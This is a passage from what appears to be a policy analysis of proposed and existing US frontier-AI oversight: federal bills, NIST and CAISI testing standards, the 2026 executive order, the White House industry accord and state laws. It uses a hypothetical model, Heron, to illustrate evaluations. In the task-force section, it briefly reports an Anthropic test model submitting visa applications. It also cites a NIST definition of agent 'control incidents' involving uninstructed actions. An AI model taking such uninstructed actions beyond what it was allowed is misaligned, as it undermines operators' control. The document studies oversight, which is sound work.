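The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, introduced in September 2025 as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would also put the government in charge of testing. The Energy Department would have to set up the testing program within 90 days of enactment. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and parameters on request, and could not release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without complying. The bill will expire with the current Congress in early January unless it becomes law first.

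The Energy Department is a reasonable choice because its national laboratories design nuclear weapons, run some of the world's largest computers and employ many people with security clearances. Their staff can test whether a model gives useful help with a weapon without having to tell outsiders what would count as useful help.

SAFE goes further than the 2025 bill in two respects. The 2025 bill's ban applied only to release, so Tamarack's engineers could still have used Heron internally. On superintelligence, the department would have drawn up options for Congress, including nationalization, whereas SAFE would give CAISI a power it could use without a further vote. The older bill's great advantage is speed, because 90 days is a sixth of SAFE's waiting period, but it could move that fast only by making developers take part in a program before anyone had written the standards for passing it.

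### Government testers or private ones

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defended private verifiers in June as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". They can hire in a week, pay market salaries and drop a method that has stopped working. The main federal pay scale stops just under $200,000 a year, far below what the leading AI companies offer good researchers. But the Institute for Security and Technology thinks a government team could be faster than private assessors, because there are only about five frontier companies and the private industry would have to start from scratch.

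Pay is the easier problem to solve. Contractors run almost all of the Energy Department's laboratories, so most of the scientists there are not on the federal pay scale. Congress could let CAISI use the same arrangement, or exempt its evaluators from the scale, as it has done for some financial regulators. At $600,000 each, 57 evaluators would cost about $34 million a year. A levy on the five companies could cover that, much as nuclear plants pay most of their regulator's costs.

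According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their own evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. A company could still hire a friendlier evaluator the next year. The strongest reason to prefer government evaluators is that companies cannot replace them.

Government testers have a stronger claim than private ones to see dangerous information, but their claim to see commercial secrets is more doubtful. Those with clearances can compare Heron's answers on pathogens with classified research, which most private firms could not do. Federal law also makes it a crime for an official to leak a trade secret, but a single agency with staff in all five companies would be an attractive target for spies. The government may also have its own uses for what it finds. If an evaluator discovers that Heron can break into foreign networks, some officials will want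 to restrict the model, while others will want to use it for that purpose. This is a good reason to keep the testing in Commerce and away from the intelligence agencies.

Inspectors who are independent of a company are not always strict with it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and moves them after at most seven years so that they do not grow too close to the staff. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel on top of the reactor. The commission's inspectors at the plant had missed the damage. The commission had also let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection, and its inspector general concluded that it did so in large part to save the owner money.

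SAFE's evaluators would also face pressure from their superiors. They would work for the Commerce Department, whose Secretary would decide whether to block a model. The president can dismiss the Secretary at any time. A Secretary who wanted Heron on the market could ignore a bad result, and the public might never hear of it. A bad result would be harder to suppress if it came from private verifiers who must publish a summary of each report.

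Congress could get much of that protection by requiring evaluators to send their findings to the relevant committees at the same time as the Secretary, and to publish a version without the dangerous details. With that change, government staff would be the better choice for testing the most capable models for hacking and weapons skills. Private testers would still be worth paying for a second opinion, especially when the Secretary overrules the government evaluators.

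## The VET AI Act and the standards written by NIST

The SAFE AI Act would hold models to federal safety standards that CAISI has yet to write. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has written standards since 1901, and companies are usually free to ignore them. The VET AI Act, a bill by Senators John Hickenlooper of Colorado and Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia, would likewise have NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators of AI systems, and companies would not have to hire an evaluator.

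### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Most American technical standards come from private committees, where engineers from competing companies negotiate a text that nearly all of them can accept. NIST supplies research and some of the engineers. It also publishes its own guidance, which its staff draft and then revise after taking public comments for a month or more. NIST cannot fine anyone for ignoring this guidance.

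Voluntary standards work well when companies gain from matching one another, as with the size of a bolt, but less well when one party pays and others benefit. In 1904, fire crews from other cities came to help fight a fire in Baltimore, but their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. NIST, then the National Bureau of Standards, helped develop a national coupling, but a century later only 18 of the 48 largest American cities had adopted it. Safety testing has the same problem, since Tamarack would pay for the tests and other people would get most of the protection.

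A voluntary standard becomes binding when someone with legal authority adopts it. In 2015 NIST published about 110 security requirements for companies that handle sensitive government information. The Pentagon wrote them into its contracts and gave contractors until the end of 2017 to comply. At first contractors vouched for their own compliance, but under a 2025 rule the Pentagon is phasing in checks by accredited private assessors. States can also encourage companies to follow a standard without requiring it. Since January 2026, a Texas law has let companies cite substantial compliance with NIST's guidance on generative AI as a defense.

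Congress could make a NIST document on AI binding with a single sentence, but the document would have to contain something a company can violate, as the contractor requirements do. One of them requires administrators to log in with more than a password, which an assessor can check.

### What an auditor could do with NIST's AI documents

NIST's best-known document on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, advises organizations on how to govern, map, measure and manage the risks of their AI systems. It recommends regular assessments by independent assessors or by internal experts who did not build the system, but lets each organization decide how much risk to accept. An auditor could use the framework to report that Tamarack has no process for measuring Heron's hacking ability, but could not use it to conclude that Heron is too good at hacking, because the framework sets no limit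 on that ability. A 2024 supplement on generative AI adds more than 200 suggested actions but no limits on what a model may do.

CAISI's guidance deals more directly with testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a computer can score. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyze and report the results, and its intended readers include third-party evaluators. An auditor could use the draft to fault Tamarack for never explaining why it chose its 100 hacking tasks. The auditor would be criticizing the company's report, not passing or failing Heron itself.

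A companion document deals with statistics. According to Executive Gov, it separates benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The difference could decide a legal case. Suppose Heron always solves 48 of the 100 hacking tasks, never solves 32, and solves each of the other 20 half the time. Its average score is 58. If it tries each task once, chance affects only the 20 uncertain tasks:

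margin for these 100 tasks ≈ 2 × √(20 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 4.5 tasks

So Heron clearly exceeds a limit of 50 on this list. For all hacking tasks of the same kind, the margin of error is about 10 points, because a different 100 tasks might have been harder. Running every task ten times would cut the margin for this list to about 1.4 points, but the margin for all such tasks only to about 9. A rule about a fixed list is therefore much easier to enforce than a rule about hacking ability in general, but also easier to cheat. Secret tasks would make cheating harder, and NIST has begun to build something similar. In July it announced a program that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

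The newest draft concerns uplift, the amount by which a model improves people's ability to do something. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened it for comment on November 24. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, which the federal government now says in place of artificial intelligence, according to Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.) An uplift study of Heron might give 60 volunteers a harmless laboratory task that resembles weapons work. Half of them use Heron and half use only a search engine. If 12 succeed with Heron and six without, then

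uplift = 12/30 − 6/30 = 20 percentage points

The margin of error is about 23 points, so Heron may not have helped at all. With 120 people in each group and the same success rates, the margin would fall to about 12 points, and the result would be strong evidence that Heron helped. Good guidance could stop a company from running the small study and announcing that it found no significant uplift. Someone would still have to decide whether a 20-point uplift is too much. Comments close on February 22, 2027, so the new Congress will probably be debating its bills before NIST has a final text.

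The NIST document an auditor could use most is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. It lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, including monitoring for unexpected activity, strengthening containment before an agent resumes work, and notifying the government. An auditor could check a company's logs to see whether it did these things. The document also defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's policies or controls. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act needs a definition of a near miss that excludes the routine blocks an agent meets every day, and it could reasonably start with "significant" and "uninstructed."

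Other NIST drafts are less usable as tests. A November report (NIST, 2026) classifies attacks on AI systems and defines terms for them. This helps auditors use words such as "poisoning" consistently, but it doesn't establish whether a system passes. More broadly, AI standards often lack clear metrics, according to GovCIO's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*.

CAISI also evaluates particular models and publishes some of the results. Since mid-2025, the models named in NIST's list of the center's work have been Chinese: several from DeepSeek, and the GLM series from Z.ai. One likely reason is that CAISI can download open-weight models without asking anyone. These evaluations describe what a model can do, but CAISI cannot fail a model because there is no legal limit to compare it against. The American models that the bills are mainly about get no public federal rating.

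### CAISI's money, staff and leadership

The Biden administration created the center in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, and in the fall of 2026 it took its present name, which includes "super intelligence". By then, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had given it seventeen tasks, according to NIST, ranging from security research to analysis of foreign competitors.

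CAISI's leadership has been unstable. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, ABC News, 2026) reports that the administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

The Associated Press reports that the center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) also reports that Congress appropriated "up to $10 million" for fiscal 2026. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, gives a figure of $15 million, but the lower figure is safer because two independent reports support it.

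The Associated Press calls the center "tiny" and mentions departures but gives no headcount. If each employee costs $250,000 in salary, benefits and overhead, the center's $10 million budget could pay for at most about 40 people, with nothing left for computing. Testing five companies' models every week under the SAFE AI Act could take 57 evaluators. At $600,000 each, they would cost more than three times that budget.

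Congress has moved toward giving the center more resources. On June 25 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's lead Republican sponsor, to establish the center in law and authorize $20 million a year through fiscal 2032. According to Roll Call, Obernolte called that sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right number. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

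The Associated Press also reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why its reports on the safety of certain AI systems had stopped. The first claim is too broad, because NIST's list includes an entry on GLM-5.3, which came out on August 14, followed by the incident practices in October and the uplift draft in November. It more fairly describes what the public learns about American models.

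### What the VET AI Act would do

Hickenlooper first introduced the VET AI Act in July 2024. Companies were making claims about their safety testing "without any external verification", according to the Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, and he wanted AI to have something like the financial industry's auditors. The bill expired at the end of that Congress, and he and Capito reintroduced it on July 31, 2025. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, joined them in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *VET Artificial Intelligence Act*. The bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was reintroduced, and LegiScan's *US SB2615* shows no action since. It will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

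The U.S. Senate's *VET Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives NIST a year to write voluntary guidelines for "assurance", the bill's word for checking an AI system. Internal assurance is a company's evaluation of its own system, by staff whose reporting lines encourage impartiality. External assurance comes from a "nonaffiliated third party". In either case, the evaluator can verify the developer's claims or look for significant errors, vulnerabilities and weaknesses in governance. Because either kind of check is enough, a third party that confirmed that Heron solved 31 of 100 tasks under Tamarack's conditions would have provided external assurance, even if it never examined whether the conditions were too easy.

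The bill defines an outside evaluator fairly strictly. The evaluator may not share owners or employees with the developer, must know the relevant technical fields, and must "demonstrate financial independence", which the bill doesn't define. A firm that gets 90 percent of its income from Tamarack should probably fail that requirement, but the bill sets no percentage. It also doesn't specify whether the developer may choose and pay the evaluator.

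The bill covers far more than frontier models, since its definition of an AI system would include a program that sorts job applications. It lists consumer privacy, harm to individuals, dataset quality, documentation and internal controls as subjects for the guidelines, and these suit such programs better than they suit Heron. The bill doesn't mention biological weapons, hacking or loss of control. NIST could fit some of these dangers under harm to individuals, and the guidelines must account for each system's risks, but a committee seeking consensus might spend most of its year on privacy.

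The Act's most useful provision for frontier testing would have NIST recommend the minimum information and technical resources that a developer should give an evaluator. If the guidelines called for a version of Heron without its safeguards, Tamarack could still refuse, but the evaluator could then report that Tamarack had offered less access than NIST recommends. Customers and insurers would understand such a report.

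Certification of AI evaluators would come later, if at all. Within 90 days of the guidelines, the Commerce Secretary would appoint a committee of up to 20 people, drawn from AI companies, universities, unions, civil rights groups and others. The committee would study how other fields license or accredit inspectors and recommend qualifications for AI evaluators. The bill does not require the Secretary to act on the committee's advice. If the president had signed the bill on July 1, 2027, the guidelines would be due on July 1, 2028, and the committee's report as late as September 29, 2029, by which time a developer that releases a model every four months would have released six.

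The Secretary would also study whether there are enough capable evaluators, and whether laboratories that NIST already accredits could do the work. Encryption products offer a precedent. Their makers hire an accredited private laboratory, which tests each product against a NIST standard. NIST and its Canadian partner review the laboratory's report and decide whether to issue a certificate. Federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive information must buy certified products. The reviews have been slow, and makers have sometimes waited more than a year. The program also depends on a standard that specifies exactly what a product must do, and no such standard exists for Heron.

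The two sponsors value the bill for different reasons. Capito, in a quote published by her office, stresses that the guidelines are voluntary and will help the systems "that choose to adopt them". Hickenlooper presents them as preparation for rules that Congress has not yet written. He has the better argument for passing the bill, because voluntary guidelines alone would mostly attract developers who expect to do well. But to serve as preparation, the guidelines have to come before the rules. If Congress enacted the VET AI Act and the July text of the FRONTIER Act on the same day, the rules for IVOs would be due after 180 days and the guidelines for evaluators six months after that. Congress could fix this by giving NIST a shorter deadline for a first version limited to frontier models and built on the drafts NIST already has.

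### NIST's place in each plan

The five other plans agree that the Commerce Department should be in charge and disagree about which part of it.

| Plan | Who would run the system | What CAISI or NIST would do |
|---|---|---|
| VET AI Act | No one; testing stays voluntary | NIST writes guidelines for evaluators |
| June 2026 draft | CAISI | CAISI licenses IVOs, evaluates models and writes voluntary guidelines |
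| July FRONTIER Act | A new Under Secretary for AI Security | No licensing role |
| November revision | A new Office of AI Security | No licensing role |
| MONITOR Act | A new Commerce regulator | The new regulator oversees evaluations instead |
| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary, with government evaluators | CAISI sets safety standards and can limit the pace of development |

The June draft would have changed CAISI the most. Its text on the center came, as DLA Piper notes, from the Future of AI Innovation Act, an older bipartisan measure about evaluation. Obernolte and Trahan added the power to license private auditors. They would also have moved CAISI out of NIST and given it what the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) calls an "expanded, quasi-regulatory role". The $100 million a year would have been ten times CAISI's present budget, and the center could also have collected fees from IVOs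 and large developers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. OpenAI wanted a stronger CAISI too, and the framework it published that June made CAISI central to federal oversight, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

By late July the sponsors had given the licensing to an Under Secretary instead of CAISI, which has tested models for two years. The November revision creates a proper office for the job but still separates the licensing authority from CAISI's experience. The MONITOR Act keeps the same separation, which could do more harm there because an official who must approve every release needs good tests from the first week.

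By contrast, the SAFE AI Act would require more of CAISI than any other plan, and the center's current budget would not cover even the testing.

### Whether a standards body should enforce

During a debate on a biosecurity bill, one House member called NIST the nation's measurement laboratory and said it "does not regulate industry", according to the Congressional Record. A strong practical argument for keeping NIST out of regulation is that CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, and a company will show more to a laboratory that cannot punish it. Congress has protected this kind of candor before, by barring the use of NIST's reports on building collapses as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

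Enforcement could also distort the measurements. Suppose CAISI sets the limit of 50 hacking tasks, tests Heron and then decides whether Tamarack may sell it. If the limit later looks foolish, CAISI would have to admit that it had kept a safe model off the market. A laboratory that only reported Heron's score could more easily admit that the test was bad. Companies would also negotiate differently over a draft standard that could keep their products off the market.

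CAISI has its own conflict of interest. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's primary point of contact in the government. Its duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An agency that defends OpenAI against European regulators would be awkwardly placed to license OpenAI's auditors.

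One argument for giving CAISI power is that few people can test a frontier model well, and two federal offices would compete for them. Another is that good standards can go unused when one body writes them and another has to adopt them. In 2002 Congress had NIST help write guidelines for voting machines and gave a new body, the Election Assistance Commission, the job of adopting them and certifying machines. From late 2010 the commission had too few members to hold a vote, and an update proposed in 2009 wasn't adopted until 2015. Trahan's Office of AI Security, whose head would need Senate confirmation, could stall in the same way.

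NIST is also closer to enforcement than the tradition suggests. If it refuses to certify an encryption product, the maker can lose its federal customers. But NIST issued the standard behind that program in 2001 and did not issue the next version until 2019. An AI standard that went 18 years without an update would be useless for most of that time, so CAISI would need a faster procedure whether or not it had any power to enforce.

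A laboratory can face political pressure even if it has no role in enforcement. By 1952 the Bureau of Standards had found that a battery additive called AD-X2 did nothing. The bureau had no power to ban it, but other agencies could act on the result, and in 1953 Commerce Secretary Sinclair Weeks forced out the bureau's director, Allen Astin. Weeks had to reinstate him after scientists protested. CAISI may now be facing milder pressure. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House recently asked CAISI's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House could mute the center's findings to please the industry, while others hope that the attention will bring the center more money.

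On balance, the way the work is divided for voting machines is the better arrangement. CAISI would write the tests and report the scores, and a separate Commerce office would decide what happens to Heron. To fix the arrangement's weak point, CAISI's latest version of the standard would automatically become binding if that office had not adopted its own by a fixed date. Congress should also require CAISI to publish its results on American models, with dangerous details removed, by a deadline that neither the Secretary nor the White House can extend.

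## The White House's own demands for model testing

CAISI already tests some American models before release, with their developers' agreement. Its predecessor signed the first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In the spring of 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, according to the newsletter Superintelligence. The Trump administration has since set up two more voluntary arrangements. An executive order in June invited developers to show models with strong hacking skills to the government, and in September six companies signed an accord that calls for outside auditors.

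### The June executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects government networks and breaks into foreign ones, decides how skilled a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

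Unlike the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations, this one depends on what a model can do, so it could cover a small model that hacks well. But because the threshold is classified, Tamarack would have to ask whether Heron was over it, which the order allows while a model is still in development. The threshold also measures only hacking skill, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would fall outside it.

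Under the order, the developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to select. Newsday (2026) described this as up to a month before public release, but the planned release to partners comes earlier. If Tamarack planned to give Heron to a group of banks and power companies on June 1 and to everyone else on July 1, the government could have it from May 2, 60 days before the public. Because 30 days is a maximum, Tamarack could also offer only three days.

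The order does not specify what the government must do with the model in that time. It requires no test report and no finding that the model is safe. Much of the order concerns defending computer networks, so officials might spend the month fixing weaknesses that Heron found in government software and never examine Heron's own safeguards.

An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days. PPC Land (2026) reports that Trump was due to sign it in late May but put it off after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. On August 3 and 4, the White House went over the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). It did not publish the framework, and on September 9 a coalition of advocates asked Trump to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI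 Framework*, 2026).

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The accord covers more dangers than the order does. On September 29 Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that it asks of companies with frontier models:

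- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

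The first layer includes training, so an auditor could look into the six weeks when only Tamarack's engineers were using Heron. The June order has no comparable provision. Microsoft, which has agreed to let CAISI test its models, is not among the six signatories.

In a social media post on October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent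 as members.

The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The period ends on February 12, 2027, early in the new Congress.

Trump didn't specify the force's powers when he announced it, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). A president can direct federal agencies but needs authority from a statute or the Constitution to impose duties on private companies. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without such authority, even during the Korean War. A social media post doesn't provide it, so in practice the force has to rely on the powers its members hold in their other jobs.

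The force's leaders have nonetheless talked like regulators. In October the force took its first "action" after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) attributes the account of that incident to a State Department spokesman. The leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Michael is to build a system for developers to report breaches and other problems early. But the force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

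### The auditor deadline of December 31

On December 3 the force and the six companies agreed on deadlines for the accord's promises. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

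The deadline applies only to the six signatories, so a developer that never signed the accord does not have to hire an auditor under it. The commitments do not provide for the government to approve auditors, so each company chooses its own. They also set no date for finishing an audit. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the new controls are supposed to monitor.

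The dates are in an awkward order. An auditor that Tamarack hired on December 31 might have no internal standards to check the company against until the end of January. If the auditor helped write those standards, it would later be judging its own work. The board committee might also have no audit results to discuss at its first meeting.

Under the accord, the auditor reports to the company's board, whereas under the July FRONTIER Act it would report to the government and the company at the same time. A board committee can be useful because directors can dismiss a chief executive who ignores a warning. But the directors of an AI company also answer to shareholders who profit when it releases models quickly, and the people a dangerous model might harm are not represented on the board.

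A company that misses the deadline faces no penalty under the accord. One possible legal route is through the Federal Trade Commission, where Ferguson also works. It can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has brought many cases over broken privacy promises. If Tamarack never hired an outside auditor but advertised that one had checked Heron, the commission might have a case. But Faisal reports that the White House describes all of the measures as things the companies "will aim" to do, and it would be much harder to prove that Tamarack had never aimed to hire an auditor.

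Five of the six companies had made a similar promise in 2023, when Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia signed the Biden White House's voluntary commitments, which included internal and external security testing before release. Three years later, outside testing still happened only on terms the companies accepted, which is a poor sign for a second voluntary promise. But the new promise has dates, so reporters can ask each company in January for the name of its auditor.

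Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization for safety standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He knows this arrangement well from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a similar organization for stockbrokers. That organization can fine or expel its members, and expulsion is a serious penalty because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong. But Tamarack could keep selling Heron even if an AI organization expelled it.

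### Does the administration already approve releases?

The June order states that it authorizes no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) likewise reports that the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch. Hashim and colleagues wrote in the newsletter Transformer that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize what the administration already does, but the documents don't support that as a description of existing law. If Tamarack released Heron tomorrow without showing it to anyone, it would break neither the order nor the accord, but the MONITOR Act would make that release illegal.

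*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026) calls the June order's arrangement "voluntary preclearance", which is more accurate than either "approval" or "self-policing". The Commerce Department has already used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, and the order does not prevent it from doing so again, because its disclaimer about licensing limits only the section in which it appears. A developer that remembers this will hesitate to release a model over the government's objections.

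How much pressure a company feels depends on what else it needs from Washington. OpenAI or Google might want federal contracts, data center permits, or help against foreign regulators, so displeasing an official could hurt them. A small developer that sells only to private customers has less to lose, and a developer in Beijing that publishes its models' parameters has even less.

Trump's repeated rejection of mandatory rules is compatible with this record, because a president can oppose general rules and still intervene against particular models. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, and he has called the accord "morally binding". Having no rules makes intervention easier, since nobody can accuse an official of departing from them. So the administration can sometimes stop a release, and the largest developers know it, but they do not need its permission to release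 a model.

### The administration's reasons and its critics

The June order's opening section attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". *Trump creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to coordinate US AI strategy* (The American Bazaar, 2026) reports that Trump has also argued that restrictions could give China an advantage. That argument was a good reason to prefer a 30-day review to a 90-day one, but it is a weaker reason to make the review voluntary, because a compulsory 30-day review would delay a model no longer than a voluntary one that the developer accepted in full.

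The administration's better argument is its speed. The agencies produced a testing framework in about two months, and the auditors are due three months after the companies signed the accord. Under the July FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a verifier's first regular report might not come until June 2029, even if Congress passed the bill in mid-2027.

According to Mascellino, the accord's text also accepts that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start" in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). On that view, the companies are trying out a system that Congress could copy once everyone had seen which parts worked. Congress would need to see the results to do that, but the auditors report to boards.

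Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told CGTN (2026) that the June order was an important step but that "voluntary frameworks are not enough". He wants the government to be able to block systems that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. Eastern Mirror reports that Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, complained that the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled in its first year". ARI and its allies object mainly to the secrecy. In their letter, they describe a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems under rules that outsiders cannot read.

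These criticisms don't show that the government should have waited for Congress. A voluntary test this winter is better than no test until 2029, and the administration can run its arrangement while Congress writes a permanent one. The administration's argument about speed therefore supports the accord but gives no reason to oppose a statute.

### What a statute would add

The most obvious addition is a penalty. A company that ignored the December 31 deadline would owe nothing, while one that failed to hire a verifier under the July FRONTIER Act could owe $1 million a day. Penalties also protect the companies that comply. If five developers each spent a month on an audit and a sixth skipped it, the sixth could release its model first. A law that applied to all six would remove that advantage.

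Court review would help both the companies and the public. The June order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. If officials kept Heron for 50 days or gave a copy to a rival, Tamarack could not sue them for breaking the order, though it might have a claim under another law. Export controls offer little more protection, because the main export statute, passed in 2018, exempts decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of agency action. Congress could write a right of appeal into a testing law. Khan notes that with binding rules, agencies must also give public notice, take comments and explain the reasons for each change, which makes it harder for regulated companies to capture the regulator.

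A statute could also require test results to be published. At present an outsider can't find out how Heron scored on the NSA's benchmark, and might never learn whether an auditor had found serious faults. The scores may need to stay secret, since they could show attackers which models to use. But the public could nearly always be told that a test took place, who ran it, and whether the developer fixed the problems.

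The June order makes everything in it "subject to the availability of appropriations", so it depends on existing money. The president can move staff between projects, but only Congress can create a new budget for CAISI or charge the AI companies a fee to pay for testing.

The last difference is how long the arrangement would survive. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report the results of their safety tests on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order was compulsory and relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, although critics disputed whether the act authorized it. Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) still lists the removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies"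 among Trump's achievements.

The next president could revoke the June order just as quickly in January 2029, and Trump could do it sooner. Repealing a statute would take a vote of both chambers and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A hostile president could still enforce the law weakly or leave its offices unstaffed, but the companies' duties would remain law, and a later administration could enforce them.

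## State frontier AI laws and federal preemption

Three states already require some of what is voluntary under the White House accord. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois also requires an outside audit. Congress could override all three laws. Trahan's June draft and July bill would have done so, but her November revision would not.

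### What the three laws require

The laws cover almost the same companies. Each applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Not required; developers disclose any use of outside evaluators | Not required; similar disclosure | Required every year |
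| Published | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Much the same | Much the same, plus audit results |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |

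The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), would require Tamarack to publish a report when it releases Heron and to summarize "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Tamarack could lawfully say that none were involved. If it falsely claimed that an outsider had tested Heron, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

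Tamarack would also have to follow its own framework, so letting engineers use Heron for six weeks before the promised hacking tests would break California law. The state would probably need a whistleblower to find out. Tamarack would regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use, but no outsider would check the summary against the company's logs. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warned that without third-party verification, the state might enforce the law only in "fairly egregious" cases.

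A July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits starting in 2030, a date meant to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law omitted the audit requirement. New York's legislators also dropped an auditor requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

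Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amendments brought it close to California's law and gave rulemaking and enforcement to the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers will pay for the office that oversees them, an arrangement California lacks. The department can also consider additional "reporting or publication requirements", MultiState notes. It could probably use that power to make Tamarack publish more about its outside testing, but it probably couldn't require the company to hire a tester.

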